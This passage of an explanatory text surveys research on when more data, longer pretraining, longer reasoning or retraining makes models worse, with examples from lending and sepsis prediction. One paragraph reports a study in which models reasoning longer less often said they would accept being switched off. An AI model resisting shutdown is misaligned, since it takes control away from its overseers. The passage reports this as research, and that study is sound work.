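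The study is better evidence about the models of its time than about the effect of size alone, because developers had also changed how they trained the later models, especially in the GPT family. Training that rewards helpful answers could by itself reduce refusals. The models in the study are also several generations old. The lasting lesson is to count wrong answers and refusals separately, since a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

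### When longer pretraining harms the finished model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a purpose such as following instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining could lead to a worse model after fine-tuning.

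Springer and colleagues' main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies on the same set of conversations, choosing the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

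The harm also depended on the kind of fine-tuning and the measure of performance. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on images. But when pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, the fine-tuned model got worse at some text tasks, including questions about everyday physical common sense.

They saw no such decline in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible reason is that the larger model had seen far less text for its size, about 430 tokens per parameter against 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger model's decline would begin at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter, so such ratios are close to normal practice. But the effect of the ratio on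 when the decline begins remains untested.

The learning rate also confounds the comparison. Developers usually lower it during pretraining, so OLMo-1B's later copies differed from its earlier ones in learning rate as well as in tokens seen. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites a report that pretraining without this decay improves later fine-tuning. If so, the low learning rate at the end of pretraining may account for some of the harm.

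This probably does not explain the whole effect. Springer and colleagues also trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, again choosing the best learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting general text on four of the six tasks, and worse at the new task itself on two.

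### Why more pretraining can make a model fragile

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that a change of a given size to the parameters does more damage as pretraining goes on. They first showed this without fine-tuning, by adding random noise to the parameters of the small models. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. At first, the gains from pretraining outweighed this extra damage, but later they did not, so the perplexity of the noisy models fell and then rose.

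A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two $d\times d$ matrices in turn and has to learn $d$ independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots>\sigma_d$. Such a network learns the strongest patterns first, and each pattern $i$ that it has not yet learned adds $\sigma_i^2$ to the loss.

Now add independent noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every entry of both matrices. The network stores a learned pattern as a factor of $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$ in each matrix. Noise in the first matrix is multiplied by the factor in the second, which adds $d\gamma^2\sigma_i$ to the expected squared error, and noise in the second matrix adds the same amount. Apart from a constant, the loss after learning $n$ patterns and adding the noise is therefore

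$$L_n=\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2+2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i,$$

and learning pattern $n$ changes it by

$$L_n-L_{n-1}=\sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n).$$

The benefit of learning a pattern grows with the square of its strength, but the damage from noise grows only linearly. Strong patterns are therefore worth learning, but learning one weaker than $2d\gamma^2$ does more harm than good. The table shows this for patterns of strength 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 at two noise levels.

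| Patterns learned | Loss without noise | Loss with $2d\gamma^2=0.4$ | Loss with $2d\gamma^2=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.85 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.65 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 10.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.00 | 11.25 |

Pretraining should stop after two patterns with the stronger noise but continue to the end with the weaker noise. The right amount of pretraining therefore depends on how much the developer will change the model afterwards.

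Random noise only roughly approximates fine-tuning, which changes parameters to fit a new task. In the same kind of network, Springer and colleagues proved that longer pretraining eventually harms performance on the original task after fine-tuning on a sufficiently different one, if nothing keeps the parameters near their pretrained values. Penalizing movement away from those values or lowering the learning rate delays the harm, but also makes the model learn the new task less well. If the best learning rate for the new task falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, performance on both tasks can continue to improve.

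The theory explains the small experiments well, but it doesn't predict when a large model will reach the turning point. The strengths of the patterns in a real language model are unknown, and its layers are not linear.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Longer reasoning uses more computation for each question and usually helps on hard problems, but Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which it makes performance worse.

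The simplest task tells a model that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Another version adds irrelevant computer code. To vary the length of reasoning, the researchers asked for a certain amount of it in some experiments. In others, they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

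| Task | Model | Accuracy with short reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| The same, with five irrelevant statements | DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% | About 80% |

The models' written reasoning suggests how this happened. They tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details. Familiar wording could also mislead them. Gema and colleagues wrote a question that resembled the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Some models attempted the birthday calculation anyway. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when the researchers added more irrelevant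 statements, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In a task closer to the lender's work, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, having a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, and its predictions became less accurate. Adding eight or 16 examples of real students and their grades largely removed the problem. A lender that uses a language model to value flats should therefore include some actual sales in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to rely on plausible guesses about what affects prices.

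The results varied widely across models and tasks. On the counting task with irrelevant code, o3 improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning. On logic puzzles, longer answers were generally less accurate when models chose their own length, but results were mixed when the researchers requested a particular length.

This difference matters because a long answer can be a symptom of trouble as well as a cause. A model may keep writing because it has gone wrong and hasn't found an answer. Comparing short and long answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70 to 30 per cent appeared only in that comparison, not when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4's results on the counting tasks got worse in both kinds of experiment, so they are stronger evidence that longer reasoning itself can do harm.

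Another objection is that the tasks include irrelevant statements only to mislead the model. Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic tests. They acknowledge that most of their tasks are artificial, but suggest that such tasks may understate the problem in complex real settings. The tasks could just as well overstate it, because the irrelevant material in real prompts, such as pages of standard wording in a surveyor's report, is not usually a puzzle chosen to resemble the question.

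Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. This is weak evidence of a general danger, because the researchers tested 15 safety-related tasks and focused on this one for its clear trend, while most of the others showed flat or noisy results. A stated preference in a multiple-choice test also doesn't show how a model would act. Still, the result shows that a model's answers in a safety test with short reasoning may change when it reasons for longer.

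Training can change how a model uses longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports on models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After ordinary training that rewarded results, longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. After training that also rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. A penalty for unnecessary reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though this result for sound may not hold for text.

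### Whether errors become less consistent

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it again won't help. If its wrong answers vary, repeated questions will expose the problem. Hägele and colleagues used the bias-variance decomposition to separate these cases. Earlier sections averaged over models trained on different data. Here, the average is over repeated answers from one model, usually at least 30 for each question, so variance measures how much that model's answers differ. The researchers define

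$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

This fraction was higher when models reasoned or acted for longer on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Harder questions also take longer, which could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer answers were clearly less consistent.

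Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and, for most models, slightly reduced incoherence. So although an unusually long answer is a warning sign, a larger budget won't necessarily make the errors less consistent.

The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the fraction of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, models of different sizes were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

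The fraction of a model's error that comes from variance can rise even when the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 for each. The fraction rises from 25 to 50 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the fraction would choose the small model, even though it has twice the variance and four times the total error.

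Averaging answers reduces variance but not bias. With ten independent answers, the large model's error in this example would fall by almost half, from 0.10 to 0.055, while the small model's would fall by less than a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.31. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with OpenAI's o4-mini that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging works when a model reads a report, but not when it takes a series of actions that it cannot undo, such as sending loan offers.

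Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their experiments support this only for tasks like theirs, where the right answer was clear and training aimed at roughly what people wanted. They accept that bias could dominate if training rewarded the wrong objective. The contest's proverb task shows a consistent error of that kind.

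### What to check before scaling up

A developer should test the finished system on the task it is meant to perform, because a lower average loss can hide all the declines described here. For each change, the table lists a comparison to make beforehand and an early sign of trouble.

| Planned change | Comparison to make | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | At least three sizes from one family, with separate scores for negations, altered standard phrases and planted instructions | Accuracy below chance, or fewer refusals accompanied by more wrong answers |
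| Longer pretraining | Several saved copies, each fine-tuned with its own best learning rate | The same small random change to the parameters does more damage to later copies |
| Longer reasoning | The same questions with no, short, medium and long reasoning, several times each | Longer answers to the same question are less accurate or disagree more |

The developer should test at least three model sizes, because two cannot reveal a U-shape. If accuracy falls from a small model to a medium-sized one, it may recover or fall further at the next size. The tests should also use the exact prompts planned for the working system, since including one solved example in the prompt changed the trend on several contest tasks.

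The drops that Springer and colleagues found were only 2 or 3 per cent, so a small test could miss them. As in the earlier comparison of two pricing models, the only questions that matter are those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 10 per cent of the test, a drop of two percentage points would be borderline with 1,000 questions and clear with 4,000. A developer who searches dozens of task types for a decline needs a stricter threshold, as in the earlier search for rises in a learning curve.

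A lender that buys a language model can't change how long the supplier pretrained it, but it can compare the available versions after fine-tuning them on its own reports. It can also choose the amount of reasoning for each kind of question, such as short reasoning for finding the floor area in a report and long reasoning for comparing repair estimates, if those settings are more accurate.

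## Running and retraining a model while the world changes

A model that passes every test before release can still perform worse afterwards, because the data it is used on changes while the model stays the same. Retraining it on newer data often helps, but can also make it worse in several ways.

### What can change after release

The probability of meeting a case with features $x$ and outcome $y$ splits in two ways:

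$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The formula fitted to two flats in the section on peaking had coefficients of 3.1 for floor area and −1.5 for storey, where the true ones were 1 and 0.5. It overvalues a flat one unit above average on both by only 0.1. If the lender starts valuing equally large flats one unit below the average storey, the formula overvalues each by 4.1, even though the market has not changed.

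A change in inputs can also lower the error if it brings in more of the cases the model handles well. *Veridical Deep Learning in Hard Regimes* (Zane, 2026) derives error bounds for minimum-norm models under such changes. Whether a change helps or harms depends partly on how far the parameters outnumber the examples.

Outcome rates can change as well. In a recession the default rate might double from 2 to 4 per cent, while defaulters and repayers each look much as they did. Here $P(y)$ moves and $P(x\mid y)$ does not. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, but its probabilities are too low. The lender can correct them without retraining, by multiplying each borrower's odds of default by

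$$\frac{0.04/0.96}{0.02/0.98}\approx2.04.$$

A borrower with a predicted risk of 10 per cent then has a risk of about 18.5 per cent.

The most damaging change is in the relation between inputs and outcome, $P(y\mid x)$. Suppose that after a flood, insurers stop covering ground-floor flats near the river. A flat with the same recorded features now sells for less, and only new sales can show how much less. A lender can notice unusual inputs on the day they arrive, but may wait years to learn that a certain kind of borrower has begun to default.

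### How far old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Before release, the lender can measure accuracy only on data it already has. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined how well such measurements predict accuracy on data from elsewhere. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) writes that this work covered more than 100,000 models and 60 distribution shifts, but the relevant chapter reports just over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations, many of them on saved states of the same model.

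The researchers trained each model on one source, then tested it on new cases from that source and on cases from a different one. Accuracy was usually lower on the different source, but the drop followed a regular pattern. In one task, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018, and were scored on the region of the world where they were least accurate. A straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for 98 per cent of the variation among 162 models. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent.

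Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line. So in these tasks, more data from the old source also helped on the new one.

The line is straight only after a change of scale, the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. Miller explains it with a simple model. Two classes, coded $y=\pm1$, have normally distributed features centred on $\mu y$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy

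$$\text{acc}_{\text{old}}=\Phi\Big(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\Big).$$

In the new data, the centre moves to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

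With $d$ features, a random direction overlaps with $\theta$ by about $1/\sqrt d$, so the last term nearly vanishes when $d$ is large. Every classifier then falls on the same line, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, old accuracies of 90, 95 and 99 per cent correspond to new accuracies of about 82, 88 and 95 per cent respectively.

The derivation assumes that the world changes in a direction unrelated to the model's weights, which suggests that the line should fail when this assumption is false. If the change affects exactly the features that a model relies on, the last term can be large, and it differs from model to model. Miller and colleagues found this irregularity in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Models that were right on 95 per cent of images from familiar hospitals scored from 50 to 95 per cent at a new hospital.

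### When the line breaks or slopes downwards

Later work found that models with higher accuracy on old data sometimes have lower accuracy on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this pattern on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets, among models that differed in training time and random starting point. A team that always keeps the version with the best validation score could therefore choose the one that will do worst after release.

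*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a network that fits wrongly labelled examples exactly does so by using irrelevant features to distinguish them from correctly labelled ones. These features do little harm as long as they follow the same patterns as in training.

Suppose a model classifies a case correctly with a margin of 2 and gives a weight of 0.1 to each of $k$ irrelevant features. In the new data, each of these features moves independently by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Together they shift the score by $0.05k$ on average, with a standard deviation of only $0.1\sqrt k$. With 20 irrelevant features, the chance of a mistake is about 1 per cent. With 40 it is 50 per cent, and with 100 the model is almost certainly wrong.

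This also explains how more data can do harm. If the rate of labelling mistakes stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them for the model to memorise, so the model uses more irrelevant features. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding data raised accuracy on the old distribution and lowered it on the new one.

They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images. Among networks that fitted noisy labels exactly, those with higher accuracy on old data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. The two accuracies rose together among networks whose training was stopped early, or that were too small or too strongly regularised to fit every label. The conditions were harsh, with label noise applied at a probability of 0.5 and an artificial link between region and label. The experiment therefore shows that the relation can reverse and gives another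 reason to stop early, but it is poor evidence of how often the reversal happens.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that the line appears so often because most test collections leave out the harmful kind of change. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, testing it on new photographs of cows on grass will not reveal the flaw.

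Averages can hide the problem too, as they did with the two hospitals' X-rays. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test collections for groups of cases on which models with higher accuracy on the old data tended to have lower accuracy on the new data. Some groups contained more than half of a collection's cases. A search for such groups will tend to find them, so the results don't estimate what a typical user would encounter. But the cases within each group had related content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

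The lender can use accuracy on old data to shortlist models, but should not use it to predict how accurate the chosen model will be next year.

### What happened with a widely used sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019.

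The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations, and about one in eight of those alerts was right.

Differences in patients and definitions explain this result better than decay does, although people often cite it as a model that decayed. The test began in the year of the model's release and had no earlier measurement at the same hospital to compare against. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several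 conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* recounts outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted decision trees that each hospital system can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four systems. The old version kept running in the background so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows its performance when each site sets the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases.

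| Hospital system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. The same score therefore means different things at different hospitals, even after local adjustment. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Every site had adjusted the model, so the study cannot separate the benefit of local data from that of a better design.

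In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals before any clinician saw its output. They trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and ran it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used.

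The mix of patients mattered at least as much. Under the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the full group went home from the emergency department, and many of them were presumably easy to tell from patients with sepsis. If a hospital began using the model only on admitted patients, the AUC would drop a lot even though neither the model nor the disease had changed.

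### How models age without retraining

Dutta and colleagues detected no decline from week to week, but their study covered less than six months, which is a short time. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied longer periods in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, then tested the models at later dates without retraining them. Quality declined over time in 91 per cent of cases.

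That percentage measures how often quality fell, not by how much. The shape of the decline is more useful for planning maintenance. Some models got worse gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. Annual retraining would suit a gradual decline but could leave an abrupt failure in place for months, so the lender also needs to measure the model's quality regularly.

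Each measurement needs enough cases to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from chance. If accuracy is normally 90 per cent, a monthly check on 500 cases has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a fall to 88 per cent could easily be chance. With 2,000 cases the standard error is 0.7 points, and the same fall would be unlikely to happen by chance.

### Old records that no longer apply

Retraining on all the data the lender has collected can produce a worse model than retraining on a small part of it. Records from five years ago cause the same problem as records from another city, as described earlier for mixed sources, except that they differ more from current data as they age.

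Suppose prices rise by $g=0.5$ per cent a month, individual sales scatter around the formula with a standard deviation of $\sigma=10$ per cent, and the lender records $k=20$ sales a month. It estimates the current price level by averaging the last $m$ months. These sales are $m/2$ months old on average, so the estimate lags by $gm/2$, and

$$\text{squared error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{km}+\frac{g^2m^2}{4}.$$

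| Months of sales used | Number of sales | Error from noise (squared) | Error from age (squared) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 60 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 240 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 3.1% |
| 24 | 480 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 6.0% |

Eight times as much data makes the estimate four times worse. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, $m=(2\sigma^2/kg^2)^{1/3}$, which is 3.4 months here. A lender with more sales each month should use a shorter window, because it can discard more data and still have enough.

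Discarding old sales is a crude remedy. If the trend is steady, the lender can instead keep every record and add the sale date to its formula, though this helps less if the relation changes in jumps. A short window also has a drawback that the table doesn't show: the last three months of sales may not include a recession. Giving old records less weight is often a sensible compromise. To choose the window or the weights, the lender should train on sales up to March and test on April, then repeat this for other months. The random splits used earlier for learning curves would mix future sales into the training set and hide the problem.

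### When a model alters the data it later learns from

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain pattern of symptoms. Without extra treatment, 40 per cent of them die; with it, 20 per cent die. A model trained on records from before its release predicts that these patients have a 40 per cent risk of dying. The hospital gives the extra treatment to everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, so 200 of them die that year.

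The hospital then retrains the model on the new records alone. The death rate in those records is 20 per cent, so the retrained model raises no alert, nobody gets the extra treatment, and 400 die. The alerts return after the next retraining and the cycle repeats, so half of the models are dangerous even though each is accurate for the records it was trained on.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this situation performative prediction, in a paper of the same title. If using a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data with distribution $D(\theta)$, they call a model stable when it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

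$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

They proved that repeated retraining settles at such a point if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For example, let doctors give more treatment the higher the predicted risk, so that each point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. Retraining then gives

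$$r_{t+1}=0.40-0.5\,r_t,$$

and the predicted risk goes from 40 per cent to 20, 30, 25 and 27.5, and settles near 26.7. This prediction is accurate, but it is the risk of patients who receive the present level of care. A doctor who takes it as a reason to treat them less would be making a mistake.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated doctors acting on a model that predicts death, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They then retrained the model on the altered records. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of deaths, a single retraining lowered specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly does not flag, by 9 to 39 per cent. The range is wide because the simulations made different assumptions about how well the treatment works and how often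 doctors follow the model, and the effect in real hospitals could fall outside it.

The outcome label can depend on the model. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a case counts as sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts these orders can therefore help create a recorded case, which then counts as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, and the earlier version had already been triggering alerts at every site, so a large effect is less likely.

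A lender has a related problem, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If its model wrongly rejects everyone in one trade, no later record will correct the mistake. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise narrowly reject, and accept any losses in exchange for the information. A hospital can't withhold care at random, but it can record which predictions staff saw and what they did next. It should also keep its records from before the model's release, since they are the only ones the model has not affected.

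### When an update is better on average and worse for some people

Take 10,000 cases on which an update raises accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 400 | 600 |

The gain is real, because a lead of 100 among the 700 cases where the models differ is 3.8 standard deviations from an even split. The wrapper that accepts only proven gains would switch to the new model.

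Suppose staff have learned that the old model is reliable on 8,000 routine cases, which they accept unread, and that all of its 1,000 mistakes fall among the other 2,000, which they check. Checking catches 90 per cent of mistakes, so 100 get through. The update's 300 newly wrong cases are all routine, so they all get through, along with 60 of the 600 mistakes in the checked group. The update has reduced the model's mistakes from 1,000 to 900 but raised the team's from 100 to 360. It would help this team only if at most 11 of the 300 newly wrong cases were routine.

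These numbers are invented. Staff would eventually notice the problem, but some of the 300 people would already have received a wrong decision. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) observed the same effect with real participants, who learned from experience when to accept a classifier's recommendations. An update that made the classifier more accurate could still lower the team's performance if it introduced mistakes where people had come to trust it. Bansal and colleagues also found that retraining classifiers on more data often introduced such mistakes, in tasks that included predicting credit risk and deaths in hospital.

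They measure compatibility by the share of the old model's right answers that the new one keeps, which is $8{,}700/9{,}000\approx97$ per cent here. That sounds high, so the lender should look at the count of 300 as well. Their remedy is to penalise newly wrong answers during training. With $h_1$ for the old model and $h_2$ for the new one, training minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(y,h_2(x)\big)\,\Big(1+\lambda\,\mathbf 1\big[h_1(x)=y\big]\Big).$$

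With $\lambda=1$, each case that the old model got right counts double. Raising $\lambda$ preserves more of the old model's right answers, but past some point it also lowers accuracy somewhat. A higher $\lambda$ is a good choice when staff can't easily relearn how the model behaves. If the old model was right only by luck, or for a reason that no longer holds, preserving its answers would be a mistake.

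### A procedure for updates

1. Keep a fixed test set that no version ever trains on. Include rare and costly cases, such as houseboats and flooded basements. The current model's score on it cannot change, so a lower score for a new version points to the new version and not to the market.

2. Build a recent test set from the latest cases with known outcomes, and replace it regularly. Score the current model on it too. A fall there is the best sign that the model has aged.

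3. Compare the versions case by case. Count the newly right and newly wrong cases, overall and in each group of people, and read a sample of the newly wrong ones. If the new version wins on recent cases but loses on the fixed set, check whether the lost cases still occur. A loss on flats that nobody builds or sells any more may be acceptable.

4. Run the new version without effect. It scores live cases while the current one keeps working, and nobody acts on the new scores. Dutta and colleagues' silent trial is a good model. It can expose faults that stored data hide, such as a field that arrives an hour late. The trial has to last until enough outcomes are known. With sepsis in 2.9 per cent of encounters, 1,000 encounters would contain only about 29 cases.

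5. Prepare a way back. Keep the old model together with its data preparation and its alert threshold, since a threshold suited to one version may be wrong for another. Decide before release what would trigger a return, such as a two-point fall in accuracy or a certain number of newly wrong decisions in one group, and name the person who can order it.

The lender should tell staff about an update before it goes live and give them examples of what has changed. Returning to the old model doesn't undo decisions the new one has already influenced, or remove their effects from later training data, so the lender should record which version was in use for every case.

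### Change control plans

American medical device regulation has a formal version of this procedure. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which makes frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

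The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. It also states whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between sites.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against criteria fixed in advance and release the update.
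- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

An update that fails its criteria is not released. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application, and a plan can't be used to give the device a new purpose. The guidance also recommends telling users that the device has a plan and what each update changed.

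The main strength of this arrangement is that the manufacturer commits to a standard before seeing the new model's results, when it has less reason to bend the standard. The weakness is that poorly chosen criteria can let a bad update through. A plan that required only higher average accuracy would have allowed the update with 300 newly wrong cases. A lender that borrows the idea should include a limit on newly wrong decisions in its own plan, based on how many its staff could be expected to catch.

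## Deciding whether the system may decide

After a lender has settled how to train, test and update its model, it must still choose how much power the model's output will have. Staff can treat the output as advice and decide for themselves. The model can decide subject to review, so its answer takes effect only after someone has checked it. Or the answer can take effect without anyone's separate judgement, which gives the system decision authority. Unless the lender says otherwise, that authority passes to every later version of the model, even though a later version can be worse.

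### From rising error to decision authority

The results in earlier sections suggest an argument:

1. Developers cannot assume that the next version of a system will be better than the current one.
2. A version that has become worse on some cases may still have a better average score.
3. A system should have decision authority only if people can predict how well it will perform on the cases it decides.
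4. Therefore, a record of improvement is not enough to justify giving a system decision authority.

The premises do not rule out that people can test each version and predict its performance from the results, so they do not support the stronger conclusion that no such system should ever have authority.

Few researchers connect the two subjects. Loog and Viering survey learning curves without drawing any conclusion about authority, and they consider scientific curiosity reason enough to study the curves. The closest published arguments defend the third premise, but they don't start from the finding that more data or a larger model can raise the error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems with more autonomy need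 to be more reliable.

### Whether the next version will be better

More data usually helps. Error rose significantly in only about one in ten of the learning curves that Yan and colleagues tested, and the share was far lower for boosted trees. Loog and Viering report that many practitioners dismiss rising curves as a product of artificial examples, and they reply that nobody had shown this. Yan and colleagues' results on real datasets have since supported that reply.

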